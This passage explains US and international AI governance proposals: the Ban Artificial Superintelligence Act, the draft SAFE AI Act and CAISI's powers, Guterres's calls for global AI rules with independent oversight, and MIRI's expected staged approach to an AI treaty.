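The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the American proposal closest in aim to MIRI's. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The bill would therefore stop a lot of research, at least temporarily. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, gives no compute limit, and mentions export controls as one way to prevent other countries from building it.

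In December other members of Congress published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which might limit chips inside the United States. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models improve, or to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computing power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, but that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

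Neither bill has become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but any strict AI law would still have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for worldwide rules on AI. In September he warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. In November he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he wants common standards for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. He did not propose limits on chips or research.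 Participants at the Barbados summit where he made the November appeal asked for shared regional pools of GPUs to give more countries access to computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

MIRI expects countries to approach a treaty in stages. They would first track chips within their own borders and jointly promise not to use AI for attacks such as hacking critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits on training. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish one such channel, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
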